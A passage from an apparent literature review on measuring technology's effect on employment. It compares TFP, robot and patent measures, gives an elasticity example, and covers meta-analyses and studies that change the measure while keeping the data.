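Neither meta-analysis by Terzidis and colleagues settles whether studies using TFP, robots or patents reach different conclusions. The 2025 analysis divides technology only into product and process innovation. Even with a finer division, the results would be hard to compare because a 1% change means something different for each measure. TFP in American private businesses outside farming grew by about 1% a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate a 10% rise would take about a decade, whereas an industry can increase its stock of robots by 10% in a year.

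An elasticity based on TFP can also be largest for the least useful technology. The three machines in the earlier example each replaced the same 12 workers, a tenth of all jobs at unchanged final demand, but they raised TFP in goods by 0.1%, 2% and about 8%. The elasticities of total employment with respect to goods TFP are about −100, −5 and −1.25. A researcher who counted machines instead of measuring TFP would find the same effect for all three. An average of these elasticities would mostly reflect how many of the studies covered so-so technologies.

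Estimates are easier to compare when they come from studies that share a model. *Innovation, Technology Adoption and Employment*, a survey by Ugur, attributes the varied findings to differences in the type of innovation, workers' skills and the ways in which lost jobs can come back. *The effects of product and process innovation on employment* (2024) removes some of this variation by including only papers that follow a model developed by Rupert Harrison and others, which estimates the direct effects of new products and new processes separately. It does this partly to find out why results for process innovation contradict each other. Because all the papers follow the same model, the choice of model cannot explain differences between their results, and the analysis can concentrate on outside influences.

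### The same data with a different measure

The cleanest test is to change the measure and keep the data and method the same, but few researchers have done this. When Autor and Salomons replaced TFP with patents, and when Yin and Ogut compared ten scores for AI use, the size or precision of the estimates changed more than their direction.

Switching from TFP to labour productivity reversed Chang and Hong's result, because labour productivity also rises when firms buy in work or add capital. Buying in work distorts occupational efficiency too if the work that leaves the firm is mostly routine, so the measure's findings on replacement are most doubtful in industries that have outsourced or offshored a lot.
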